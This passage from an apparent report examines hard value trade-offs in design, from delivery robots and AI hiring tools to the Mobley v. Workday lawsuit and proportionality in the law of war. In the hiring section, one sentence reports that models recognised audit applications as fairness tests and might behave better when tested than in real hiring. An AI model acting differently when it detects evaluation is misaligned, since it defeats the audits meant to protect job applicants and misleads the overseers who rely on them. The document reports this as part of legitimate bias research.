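In 2012, Van de Poel also published a moral argument for innovation with Jeroen van den Hoven and Gert-Jan Lokhorst. It concerns "moral overload", which happens when people have more obligations than they can meet. *What Do We Have to Lose?* gives the example of Jaap, who thinks he ought to attend a protest in the United States but can't afford the flight. In a true dilemma, a person fails to fulfil a duty whatever they do, and philosophers call what is left over moral residue.

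Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel conclude that the residue gives engineers a further duty, to change the world so that people can meet all their obligations next time. The idea goes back to the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, whom 4TU's lecture slides *engineering ethics* credit. The slides apply it to privacy and security, which designers once treated as alternatives but can now sometimes provide together.

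The argument also gives designers a reason to ask how a dilemma came about. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* points out that governments faced some of their worst choices because they had earlier cut healthcare budgets. A robot company is in a similar position if it promises delivery in fifteen minutes and then finds that it can keep this promise only by blocking ramps. It should ask why it made the promise before asking how to balance it against the obligation to keep ramps clear.

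But overload and hardness don't always go together. The parent who had to leave a dying grandmother behind left a duty unfulfilled, although the right choice may have been clear. A company choosing between two reasonable limits on how long to keep its video may find neither better, yet wrong nobody by choosing either. The duty to innovate is strongest when every option wrongs someone, as when a robot would force wheelchair users into the road wherever it waited. When two options are on a par and both are acceptable, a new invention may be welcome, but nobody has a duty to look for one.

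Designers may also concentrate on problems that technology can solve and neglect the real ones, a criticism that Van de Poel acknowledges. For example, a clever waiting bay for delivery robots could distract a city from asking whether it wants them on its pavements at all.

### Hard choices at every stage

So far the conflicts have come up when designers compare finished options. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, argue that they arise throughout the development of an AI system, and that developers need to give people ways to object at each stage. They use the term "normative indeterminacy" for a lack of prior standards or consensus about what a system should do. The table gives their four stages and the tension they find in each, with robot examples added for this report.

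| Stage | Tension | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: deciding what the system is for | Including enough people, or reaching a workable decision | Do disabled pedestrians help to define "blocking", or only comment on a draft? |
| Featurisation: deciding what the model represents | Leaving out things that matter, or including things it shouldn't | Should the robot recognise wheelchairs? |
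| Optimisation: tuning and checking the system | Meeting the specification, or working well in real conditions | Is a robot safe if it keeps its distance in simulation but not in a crowd? |
| Integration: putting the system into use | Letting people leave, or giving them a say | Can pedestrians avoid the robots or get a rule changed? |

Whether a delivery robot should recognise wheelchairs is plausibly a hard choice in the strict sense. The robot has to recognise wheelchairs to give wheelchair users extra room, but doing so means sorting passers-by by disability. A design team might find neither design better, and a slightly more accurate detector might not change that.

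Some of the other tensions don't look like hard choices. A team can test its robots both in simulation and on the street, and if it does too little of one, the cause is usually a shortage of time or money. Dobbe and colleagues themselves want people to be able both to leave a system and to have a say in it. A bigger budget or a better process could often satisfy both demands in such cases, so a tension at some stage doesn't prove that anyone faces a hard choice there.

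Their proposals are useful even where the label doesn't fit. A commitment, in their sense, is a pledge developers make to stakeholders about how a system will work. Developers should settle in advance any question that would otherwise stop the system from operating, and leave the rest for stakeholders to judge. Dissent is feedback that challenges the basis of an agreement. Pedestrians therefore need a way to tell a delivery robot company that it is measuring the wrong thing, which they can't do on a form that only lets them rate the robot from one to five stars. If serious dissent persists, developers should still be able to decide not to build the system.

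Dobbe and colleagues think other approaches rely too heavily on a single kind of feedback. Researchers who assume that a precise answer exists try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Those who think no scheme could capture all human values tend to refuse systems outright, and those who think standards depend on a community's agreement look at whether outcomes are equitable. Refusal matters particularly on pavements because pedestrians can't easily opt out of encountering delivery robots, whereas customers can delete the app. An earlier version of the paper, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz's *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), mentions Phoenix residents who complained that the driverless-car company Waymo had never asked whether they wanted to take part in its tests.

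### How this differs from Chang

Dobbe and colleagues take the term "hard choice" from Chang but say that they reinterpret it. Chang developed it for an individual or an authority weighing options, while they apply it to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power. This also changes the kind of problem the term describes. If a shopkeeper is sure that the robots should take the short route and a wheelchair user is sure that they should take the detour, the two have a political conflict, which a vote or a bargain might settle, but neither faces a hard choice in Chang's sense.

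"Commitment" also has a different meaning in each theory. A developer's pledge to stakeholders is much closer to a promise than to Chang's act of will. The pledge is more suitable for design because pedestrians can hold a company to it.

Dobbe and colleagues also say that deliberation has to make the options in a hard choice "technically commensurable". This accurately describes the engineering, since a route planner eventually needs a number. For Chang, though, that number would encode somebody's decision rather than measure how much a pedestrian's time is worth.

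One example in the 2019 version blurs the theory further. Someone who wants to lose weight chooses between a banana and a doughnut for breakfast. Nutrition and taste are different in kind, but the banana is better for losing weight. Dobbe and colleagues adopt parity in that version as "a lens" for examining AI safety and don't claim that it is the best philosophical position. That is reasonable, but if the lens makes easy choices look hard, a design team will deliberate far more than it needs to.

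### Keeping a record

Designers already list values, derive requirements and invite dissent, but someone who inherits their specification can't tell which requirements came from easy choices and which from hard ones. "Wait 1.5 metres behind the ramp" and "delete video after seven days" are both lines in a specification, but changing the waiting distance to zero would be a mistake, while changing seven days to ten might be just as good. Designers would therefore need to record which trade-offs were hard, who settled them, by what authority, and how others can reopen them.

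Suppose a city council has to choose between routes P and R for lunchtime deliveries. Its entry might contain the following:

- **Options:** P and R, compared as ways to deliver lunch along a shared pavement.
- **Evidence that the choice was hard:** Members found neither route better. They agreed that faster traffic lights would improve P, but still didn't think it better than R.
- **Who decided:** The transport committee, under the council's power to license robots.
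- **Decision:** R, on weekdays between noon and two.
- **Grounds for reopening:** P's clearance score rises above 5.3, someone shows that the council overlooked an affected group, or two years pass.

The evidence matters because, without the small-improvement test, a company could excuse any neglected duty by calling it a difficult trade-off. The entry also limits what the company can claim afterwards. If a customer complains that P would have been just as reasonable, the company can honestly reply that the council had to choose and chose R, but not that R scored higher.

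The line about authority exposes a different problem, which is that designers usually lack the power to settle such choices for other people. The 2019 version describes a dispute about Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software. The American Civil Liberties Union used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched some members, 40 per cent of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold lower than it recommended for such a sensitive task. A lower threshold finds more true matches but also produces more false ones. Amazon recommended a threshold but let customers change it, and the people in the photographs had no say in that trade-off. A record with "by what authority" left blank would at least have made their lack of a say obvious.

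Once P's clearance score passes about 5.3, P wins at every weight in the range used earlier, so the choice is easy and the council's decision no longer justifies sending robots along R. A wider pavement could raise the score that far without anyone at the council noticing, so somebody has to check. Values can also change. Van de Poel lists five kinds of change, including new values, a change in the relative importance of old ones and a better understanding of what a value means. For example, when Google introduced its camera glasses, people felt the device intruded on their privacy even when it wasn't recording, so designers who had thought only about data had to think about physical space too.

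Reopening decisions has drawbacks, because people plan around settled rules and a company with good lawyers could keep asking for a new decision until it gets the one it wants. These are reasons to reopen a decision only when there are new facts, when it overlooked some of the people it affects, or on a date fixed in advance, and not merely because somebody dislikes it.

A series of revisions can also lead a company into the same trap as the booking program that ended up with a more expensive ticket after several exchanges. A company might, for example, keep video for seven days and put a clear notice on every robot. It might later switch to thirty days without a notice, which seems neither better nor worse overall, and a year later return to seven days, still without a notice. The final policy is worse than the first. To avoid this, a design team needs a record of its past choices, because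 its members change jobs.

No experiment supports this proposal, and there is little evidence for the wider method either. Van de Poel writes that there seem to be few good examples of teams designing for several values from start to finish and then systematically evaluating the result. He also says there are no good methods for checking whether a finished design embodies the values its designers intended. A record wouldn't provide such a method, but it would give evaluators a definite decision to compare with what happens on the street. A company also has little reason to write down choices the public may blame it for, so a city would probably have to make the record a condition of the licence.

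### Does consultation give grounds for choosing?

A long-standing objection, which Van de Poel attributes to Noëmi Manders-Huits (2011), is that value-sensitive design has no normative basis. Designers can interview everyone affected and list their values, such as punctuality, access, privacy and jobs, but the list doesn't determine which value should prevail. Ranking the values by how many people mentioned each would confuse what people want with what is right. Other critics raise nearly the opposite objection, that the method assumes too many universal values. Van de Poel thinks it would be unwise to tie the method to one moral theory when people disagree so much about values.

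Procedures for reaching agreement answer only part of the objection. In one such procedure, designers look for "value dams", features that some stakeholders strongly oppose, and "value flows", features that most would welcome. In a company's system for sharing code, staff disliked having their searches logged but wanted to know which code was popular, so the designers reported how often people used each piece of code but not who had searched for it. Stakeholders may also agree on a requirement for different reasons, which John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. However, agreement does not make a rule good, and van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of the most powerful and leave out people who are less visible or not yet born.

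When one option is better, the objection is correct. Stranding someone in the road is unacceptable even if most of the residents surveyed favour it, and designers need moral reasons for rejecting that option. Adding a moral theory to the method would help here, but it would help less in a hard choice. If the theory recognises several basic values, such as care, fairness and autonomy, those values will sometimes favour different designs, neither of which is better. A theory with a single measure would always give an answer, but that answer would settle the choice only for people who accept the measure.

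In those remaining cases, the reasons don't settle the choice and there are no further grounds to find, so the designers need a decision from someone entitled to make it. If the people affected have that authority, consulting them about their preferences becomes a way of letting them decide, rather than a doubtful way of finding out which option is better.

A critic could reply that designers already need moral judgment to establish that a choice is hard. They do, which is why the evidence belongs in the record, where others can dispute it. It also matters who answers, so a survey like the Chicago alderman's, which anyone could ignore, is not enough. A council that wants residents to settle a hard choice has to tell them so before it asks them, and make sure that the people who will be stepping aside can take part.

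## What is at stake when software compares job candidates?

In hiring, it is usually clear who may settle a hard choice. When neither of two candidates is better, the employer may choose between them, within the law. If the committee comparing Aye and Bea finds that neither shows more talent and then appoints Bea because the department needs someone in her subject, it has settled the choice properly. But if software ranks the applicants first, the committee may never see Aye's application, and nobody in the department will know there was a choice to make.

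*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites UK surveys which found that 62 per cent of companies use AI in hiring. Many large employers handle applications with software from Workday, an American company. Workday processed almost a million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*.

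### From several merits to one result

A recruitment chatbot asks applicants a few questions, such as whether they have a driving licence and when they could start. The employer can treat some answers as disqualifying, whatever the applicant's other merits. Such a cut-off is reasonable for the licence if the job is driving a van, but less reasonable for a minimum of five years' experience. It would exclude someone with four and a half years and superb references and let through someone with five undistinguished years, without anyone comparing the two.

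A CV ranker orders applications by how well they fit a vacancy. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes three Workday features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with the job advertisement, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants whom recruiters might approach. A program that puts applicants in a single order has to weigh their merits against each other, for instance by fixing how much experience makes up for a missing qualification. A recruiter who opens only the first twenty applications adds a cut-off, which may separate two people whose scores differ by a fraction of a point.

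Automated interviewers ask applicants questions by voice or on a screen. Some also grade the answers, combining knowledge, fluency and warmth into one score. Others only pass a recording or transcript to a recruiter.

The best evidence for the benefits of automated interviews comes from a system of this last kind. In a field experiment reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer-service jobs in the Philippines, to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers and 18 per cent more people starting work, and 17 per cent more of those hired were still there after a month. Of the applicants who could choose, 78 per cent chose the AI. These results strongly support using software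 to collect evidence about applicants, but not using it to compare them, because the recruiters did that.

Reuters reported in 2018 that a team at Amazon had begun work in 2014 on a program that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club. Engineers removed the effect of that word but could not be sure that the program would not discriminate in other ways, and Amazon gave up the project.

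Marking an applicant down for captaining a women's chess club is a plain mistake and doesn't involve a hard choice. But even without bias, the star ratings could not have shown whether two four-star applicants were equally good or on a par, and no other single score could have either.

### When two CVs suit the job equally well

Nobody seems to have tested hiring software on candidates whom careful judges consider on a par, though several researchers have tested it on candidates with very similar or identical qualifications. Their results are indirect evidence, since such candidates may simply be tied, but they show what a system relies on when merit doesn't settle the choice.

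Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 language models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, and asked which candidate was more suitable. One CV had a man's name and the other a woman's. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again, so a model judging only the qualifications would choose men and women equally often. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time. They also chose the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5 per cent of the time, which is the rate expected if they chose by order alone in about 27 per cent of cases and split evenly in the rest.

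When Rozado asked the models to score each CV separately from 1 to 10, the average difference between men and women was negligible. So the models had preferred some candidates over others they scored almost the same. This may be partly because the question required them to pick a winner. Only 0.4 per cent of the replies were invalid, a category that included refusals to choose. The CVs may also have been more alike than real ones, because language models wrote them all, though Rozado points out that finalists for a job are often closely matched too.

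The models Rozado tested are now old, and the direction of bias seems to depend on a model's age. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to offer candidates a telephone interview, showing them one candidate at a time. Each record appeared both with a name more common among Black Americans and with one more common among white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose to interview candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model showed either no significant gap or one in favour of candidates with Black names, of up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

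Names can change individual decisions even when the gap between groups is zero. Gao and colleagues also counted the pairs in which a model accepted one twin and rejected the other. Among models from 2024 onwards, this happened in 547 to 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or roughly 2 to 15 per cent. If half of these reversals favour each group, they cancel out in the average, but in each case the model still rejects a candidate it would have accepted under another name. Borderline candidates are presumably the most affected.

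It helps to let software rank candidates as tied. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. In one task the models ranked four applicants, with ties allowed. They always tied applications that were identical except for the name or a trivial detail such as a hobby, and never tied applications that differed in quality. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed an effect that survived correction for the number of tests. Candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place on average, which is at least comparable to any effect of race the researchers measured.

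These results are reassuring, with two reservations. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what the identical applications were for, 89 per cent of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real hiring. The researchers also gave the differing applications four distinct levels of quality, so a strict ranking was the right answer. Comparing Aye and Bea would be a harder test, because their records differ a great deal and neither is better.

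Applicants' own use of AI is another irrelevant influence on the comparison. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine models judge them. The judges consistently favoured letters from some models over others, and tended to favour their own. In the worst combination, about 1.8 of every 25 qualified candidates lost their place solely because of which model had written their letter. If two candidates are otherwise hard to separate, the software used to write one of the letters may decide who gets the interview.

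### Fairness measures that conflict

An employer might try to prevent such outcomes by requiring its software to treat groups fairly. To do this it needs a definition of fairness that a program can apply, and Goodman cites a survey that lists more than 21. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that three attractive conditions can hold together only in special cases. In hiring, the conditions would be:

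- **Calibration:** among applicants with a score of 80 per cent, 80 per cent would do well in the job, whichever group they belong to.
- **Balance for good candidates:** those who would do well have the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for poor candidates:** those who would not do well have the same average score in each group.

Suppose software gives every applicant a score of either 80 or 20 per cent, and the scores are perfectly calibrated.

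| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Scored 80% | 50, of whom 40 would do well | 20, of whom 16 would do well |
| Scored 20% | 50, of whom 10 would do well | 80, of whom 16 would do well |
| Average score of those who would do well | 68% | 50% |
| Average score of those who would not | 32% | 24% |

If the employer interviews everyone with a score of 80 per cent, four in five of the people it interviews from each group would do well. But it interviews 40 of the 50 good candidates in Group A and only 16 of the 32 in Group B. A good candidate from Group B can fairly complain that she had a 50 per cent chance of an interview when she would have had an 80 per cent chance in Group A.

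Better programming can't remove the conflict. Let p be the share of a group who would do well, x their average score and y the average score of the rest. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to p, so

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p,

and therefore

y = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p).

If x is the same in both groups and p is not, y has to differ between them. The only exception is when x is 1 and y is 0, which means that the software predicts everyone's performance perfectly. So unless the groups have the same share of good candidates or the predictions are perfect, at least one of the three conditions fails. (Goodman states the two balance conditions in terms of who gets a recommendation, but the proof concerns those who would in fact do well or badly.)

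Goodman infers that the choice between measures of fairness is hard, because some of them are on a par. The theorem alone doesn't establish this. It shows only that an employer has to give something up, which is also true of many easy choices.

The details of a job often favour one measure. If the software learned what "doing well" means from managers who underrated Group B, calibration only guarantees that the scores match those prejudiced ratings, and both balance conditions rely on the same ratings. The employer then has good reason to put less weight on all three measures and compare how many people it interviews from each group. If the job is instead directing air traffic and the score comes from a reliable simulator, it matters most that a given score means the same thing for everyone. Few people would accept weaker controllers to equalise the averages.

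The burden of fairness also depends on the next stage of hiring. To interview 80 per cent of the good candidates in Group B, the employer would have to add about 48 of the group's 80 low scorers, picked at random. It would then interview 68 people from Group B, of whom about 26 would do well, or 38 per cent instead of 80. If the interview is a ten-minute call, the extra interviews may be a small burden for giving good candidates in both groups the same chance. If it is a week's paid trial, the employer may reasonably refuse. Between these cases there may be a job for which neither policy is better, even if the interview were slightly shorter. Goodman is right about that job, and the employer has to decide what it stands for.

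### The same rejection from every employer

Even perfect fairness between groups would leave a problem for individuals. Two groups could get interviews at the same rate while the same people in each group were rejected every time.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is not always a serious wrong. If a manager picks the candidate with the nicer handwriting, the other candidate is merely unlucky and can apply elsewhere. Arbitrariness becomes more serious when many employers use the same rule, because it can then shut someone out of much of the job market for no good reason.

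Suppose Aye and Bea apply for ten jobs and are on a par for each, and each employer has one interview left to offer. If every employer tosses its own coin, the chance that Aye gets no interview is about one in a thousand. If all ten use software that picks Bea because of how she formats her dates, Aye is certain to get none. No single employer does anything unusual in either case, since each has to choose somebody and either candidate is a reasonable choice.

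Bone and colleagues measured this kind of agreement in ten open-weight language models from different companies. They generated realistic vacancies in 76 occupations, with a pair of candidates for each, and varied the race, gender and age of one candidate. They considered a candidate "systemically excluded" if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. If the models had judged independently and without favouring either candidate, about 1 per cent of candidates would have been systemically excluded.

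The exclusion rate rose from 5.6 per cent before post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, to 17.3 per cent afterwards. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, to which they gave more weight after post-training. An employer would want this, and someone who loses ten times to a better candidate can't complain that the decisions were arbitrary. But the models also agreed more in their biases. The post-trained versions were 3.6 per cent less likely than the raw ones to choose older candidates, and exclusion averaged 20.1 per cent for the older group against 14.5 per cent for the younger.

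These figures are a weaker guide to real job searches than they appear, because all ten models compared a candidate with the same rival for the same vacancy. A real applicant meets different rivals each time and may beat some of them. The models were also fairly small, and employers may use others. Only the close pairs matter for Creel and Hellman's argument, but the researchers didn't separate them from pairs with a clearly better candidate, so nobody knows how much of the agreement was arbitrary.

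### Drawing lots for interviews

One remedy is to use chance deliberately. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson (2024) argue that always giving a scarce good to people with the highest predicted scores can neglect the claims of everyone else. Predictions are uncertain, and people the same system ranks just below the cutoff lose out repeatedly.

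For example, an employer with 200 applicants and 20 interviews to offer could give ten places to those who are clearly ahead and draw lots for the other ten among the next 30. Each of the 30 would have a one in three chance. Someone who entered such a draw at ten employers would have less than a 2 per cent chance of getting no interviews, while someone who came 21st in the same fixed ranking every time would never get one. This works only if each employer makes its own draw. If a vendor generated one random number per applicant and used it everywhere, the same applicants would again be rejected everywhere.

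The employer also has to decide who enters the lottery. Suppose that Aye and Bea are on a par, and that a third applicant has Aye's record plus one more good paper, which makes her better than Aye but still on a par with Bea. If one place is left, a lottery among all three could give it to Aye ahead of the better third applicant. The employer should therefore first remove anyone who is worse than another person in the draw, which leaves Bea and the third applicant. A lottery among everyone within two points of the line would not do this, because it treats all differences in score within that range alike, whether or not they are meaningful.

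A lottery has drawbacks. Any band needs a cutoff, so the 41st applicant in the example is still excluded despite scoring almost the same as the 40th. Some people in the draw will be better candidates than others, but errors in the scores keep the employer from telling which. Most importantly, the draw preserves any bias already in the scores. If the software underrates older applicants, fewer of them will score high enough to enter the draw.

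Some people will also object, as Chang would, that tossing a coin is the wrong response when candidates are on a par. This objection is strongest at the end of the process, when a committee with two finalists can ask what it wants the job to become and choose accordingly. If one department commits to teaching and another to research, Aye may lose at the first and win at the second, for reasons both candidates can understand. No committee can deliberate like this about 200 applicants, so at the screening stage the realistic alternative to a lottery is a tie-break that nobody chose. A lottery is fairer than that, provided someone has checked the scores first.

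### Whether reviewers correct the software

Workday said in a statement in The Spokesman-Review that its customers keep full control of hiring and that it designs its tools around human oversight. Other vendors also point out that employers make the decisions. If recruiters corrected the software's mistakes and noticed when the choice between ranked candidates was close, much of the worry about scores would disappear.

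An experiment at the University of Washington suggests that people may not correct for bias in a hiring system's recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose applicants to interview for 16 kinds of job. Participants sometimes saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. With no recommendations, or neutral ones, they chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. With biased recommendations, their choices shifted towards whichever race the system favoured, and when the bias was severe they followed it about 90 per cent of the time. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that involving a person in the decision does not reliably reduce such biases.

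The participants had no real vacancy to fill and would not have to work with anyone they chose, so real recruiters may be more careful than they were. But the applicants they compared were about equally qualified, which is when a reviewer has least reason to overrule the software. If the software prefers Bea and the recruiter thinks either candidate would do, accepting Bea becomes a mistake only when thousands of recruiters do the same and the software always favors the same kind of candidate.

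This suggests changing what the reviewer sees. If the software flagged a hard choice, as Chang's team intends, instead of ranking the two candidates, reviewers would have no favourite to copy. It is unclear whether that would help, because a tired committee might take whichever name appears first, as most of Rozado's models did. Researchers could test this by giving one set of recruiters a ranking and another set the same candidates in random order with a note that neither is better, then comparing whom they choose and how long they spend.

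### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit filed against Workday in 2023 may do more than any other to settle who is responsible for such rankings. Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, several within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). He and the other plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its technology considers only qualifications.

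Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the case in California, dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever its purpose. On 16 May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a group. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that Mobley's allegation of a unified policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people was enough for her at that stage. Differences in the applicants' qualifications didn't matter, because they shared the injury of losing the chance to compete on equal terms. *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, from Mealey's, reports that she also thought a low score could amount to a recommendation not to hire.

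More than 15,000 people have since joined the age claim. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for class status on the wider claims too. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that two different companies built the three features, that each employer configures them separately, and that no evidence shows the features scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

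The dispute about evidence matters for hard choices as well as for bias. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because it was not in the available data. An applicant usually can't tell whether a program scored her, let alone whether she lost by a meaningful margin or a fraction of a point. Both questions would be much easier to answer if employers had to record which candidates the software scored similarly and what separated them.

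American law on race and sex also gives employers a reason to find out whether candidates are on a par. An employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that the business needs it, but applicants can still win if the employer refused an alternative that would have served the business as well and done less harm. When candidates are on a par, such an alternative nearly always exists, since a different tie-break would produce an equally good hire. A tie-break that happens to count against women would therefore be harder to defend than a demanding qualification with the same effect.

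Federal agencies are unlikely to pursue disparate impact claims, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered the two main ones to stop relying on the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private plaintiffs like Mobley can still use it. Workday has argued that federal age law does not let applicants make such claims, but the judge disagreed. In July 2026 she refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

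### Rules in Europe, Connecticut and New York

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, so they must be assessed before use and monitored afterwards. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties. It took effect on 27 July and gives employers and vendors of recruitment systems until 2 December 2027, longer than they expected, to prepare. The Act also requires human oversight by people who are able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much. The Washington experiment suggests that this awareness may not be enough.

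A Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. This gives employers there a reason to ask vendors how their software ranks closely matched candidates. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, though the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025.

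Audits in New York compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. A tool can pass even if it settles every close case by the applications' order of arrival, and ten employers can each pass even if they all reject the same person. Bone and colleagues propose that regulators run standard tests across firms to see how much their hiring biases overlap, since no employer can learn that from its own records.

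## What is at stake when a weapon system weighs lives against military advantage?

Nobody asks civilians before an air strike whether the target is worth the risk to their lives. If they die, the harm cannot be undone, whereas an applicant whom hiring software unfairly rejects can apply elsewhere or go to court. The law of war still allows armed forces to attack when they expect to kill civilians, provided that the expected harm is not out of proportion to the military gain.

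The legal rule for weighing civilian harm against military advantage is called proportionality. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States has never ratified the protocol, but Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck find that state practice has made the rule customary law in both civil wars and wars between states.

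The loss of life and the military advantage are both forecasts. Broude and Levy (2019) explain in *Outcome Bias and Expertise* that investigators are allowed to consider only the information available at the time of the attack. An attack may therefore have been unlawful even if it killed nobody, or lawful even if it killed many people.

### Lawful targets and lawful attacks

Proportionality matters only once the attacker has a lawful target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that forces may aim only at combatants, civilians directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. Even then, the incidental harm to civilians must not be excessive, and the attacker must take all feasible precautions to spare them.

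A building or bridge is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) reported on NATO's 1999 bombing of the country. It thought everyone would agree that a munitions factory meets this definition and an unoccupied church does not. Opinions differ more about things with both civilian and military uses, such as railways and telephone networks.

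Mistakes about targets can be terrible without involving a hard choice. On 14 April 1999 NATO aircraft attacked vehicles near Djakovica, believing they carried Serbian forces. The vehicles were carrying refugees, and some 70 to 75 people died. Better sensors might have prevented this. But even perfect recognition would not settle how many bystanders' deaths the destruction of a real troop convoy could justify.

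### Comparing unlike things

The committee found the principle easy to state but difficult to apply, because the comparison is often "between unlike quantities and values". Some cases are still easy to judge without a common unit. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even though a farmer is ploughing nearby.

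For less obvious cases, the committee listed four unresolved questions:

- How much is the military advantage worth relative to harm to civilians?
- What should the attacker include in the totals?
- Over what area and period should the attacker measure them?
- How much danger should a commander's own forces accept in order to protect civilians?

States could agree on definitions that settle what to include and over what period. They would still have to decide how much military advantage justifies a given loss of life, and the committee thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same answer. It also expected commanders with different training and national histories to disagree in close cases. It proposed relying on the judgment of a "reasonable military commander", which narrows down whose judgment counts without specifying how that person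 should weigh lives against military advantage.

NATO had flown 10,484 strike sorties, and the committee estimated that about 500 civilians died. It advised the prosecutor not to investigate any of the incidents it reviewed.

### How many deaths for a headquarters?

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether experts apply the principle of proportionality consistently. They questioned 289 academics who work on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. *Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) gives the detailed results.

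Participants read about an attack on an enemy's main headquarters and another on a fairly small air base. They were told that no other way of gaining the same advantage would cause less harm. They could name the largest acceptable number of civilian deaths, accept none, accept almost any number, or say they had no reasoned answer.

Between 89 and 97 per cent of the academics and officers agreed that each target was legitimate, but those who named a number of deaths gave widely different numbers. The table gives the median answer, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

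| Group | Headquarters | Air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| American public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

A quarter of the academics' answers for the headquarters were 50 deaths or fewer, and another quarter were 500 or more. A few very large answers raised the officers' average for the air base to 30,888, although their median was 50. The samples are small, with only 66 academics and 99 officers included for the headquarters.

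The experts understood the principle. They chose the extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they accepted more deaths for the more valuable target. But American academics and officers gave higher and more varied numbers than the other experts. Among American officers, the middle half of the answers for the headquarters spanned a range more than five times the median.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes the missing element as a coefficient, a number that would convert military value into permitted deaths. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* quotes him as saying that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

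### Hard, vague or mistaken

This disagreement doesn't mean anyone faced a hard choice. An academic who would accept 50 deaths and another who would accept 500 may both be quite sure of their answers. The legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer, commenting on the experiment in the same report, suggests three causes: the word "excessive" is vague, people have conflicting moral intuitions about killing civilians, and participants may have estimated the military advantage differently.

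If people gave different answers because their estimates of the military advantage differed, a fuller description of the war should bring the answers closer together. Someone who imagined that losing the headquarters would end the war had good reason to accept more deaths than someone who imagined a week's disruption. A more precise definition of "excessive" could reduce the disagreement further, but people who agreed on the facts and the definition might still weigh civilian lives differently.

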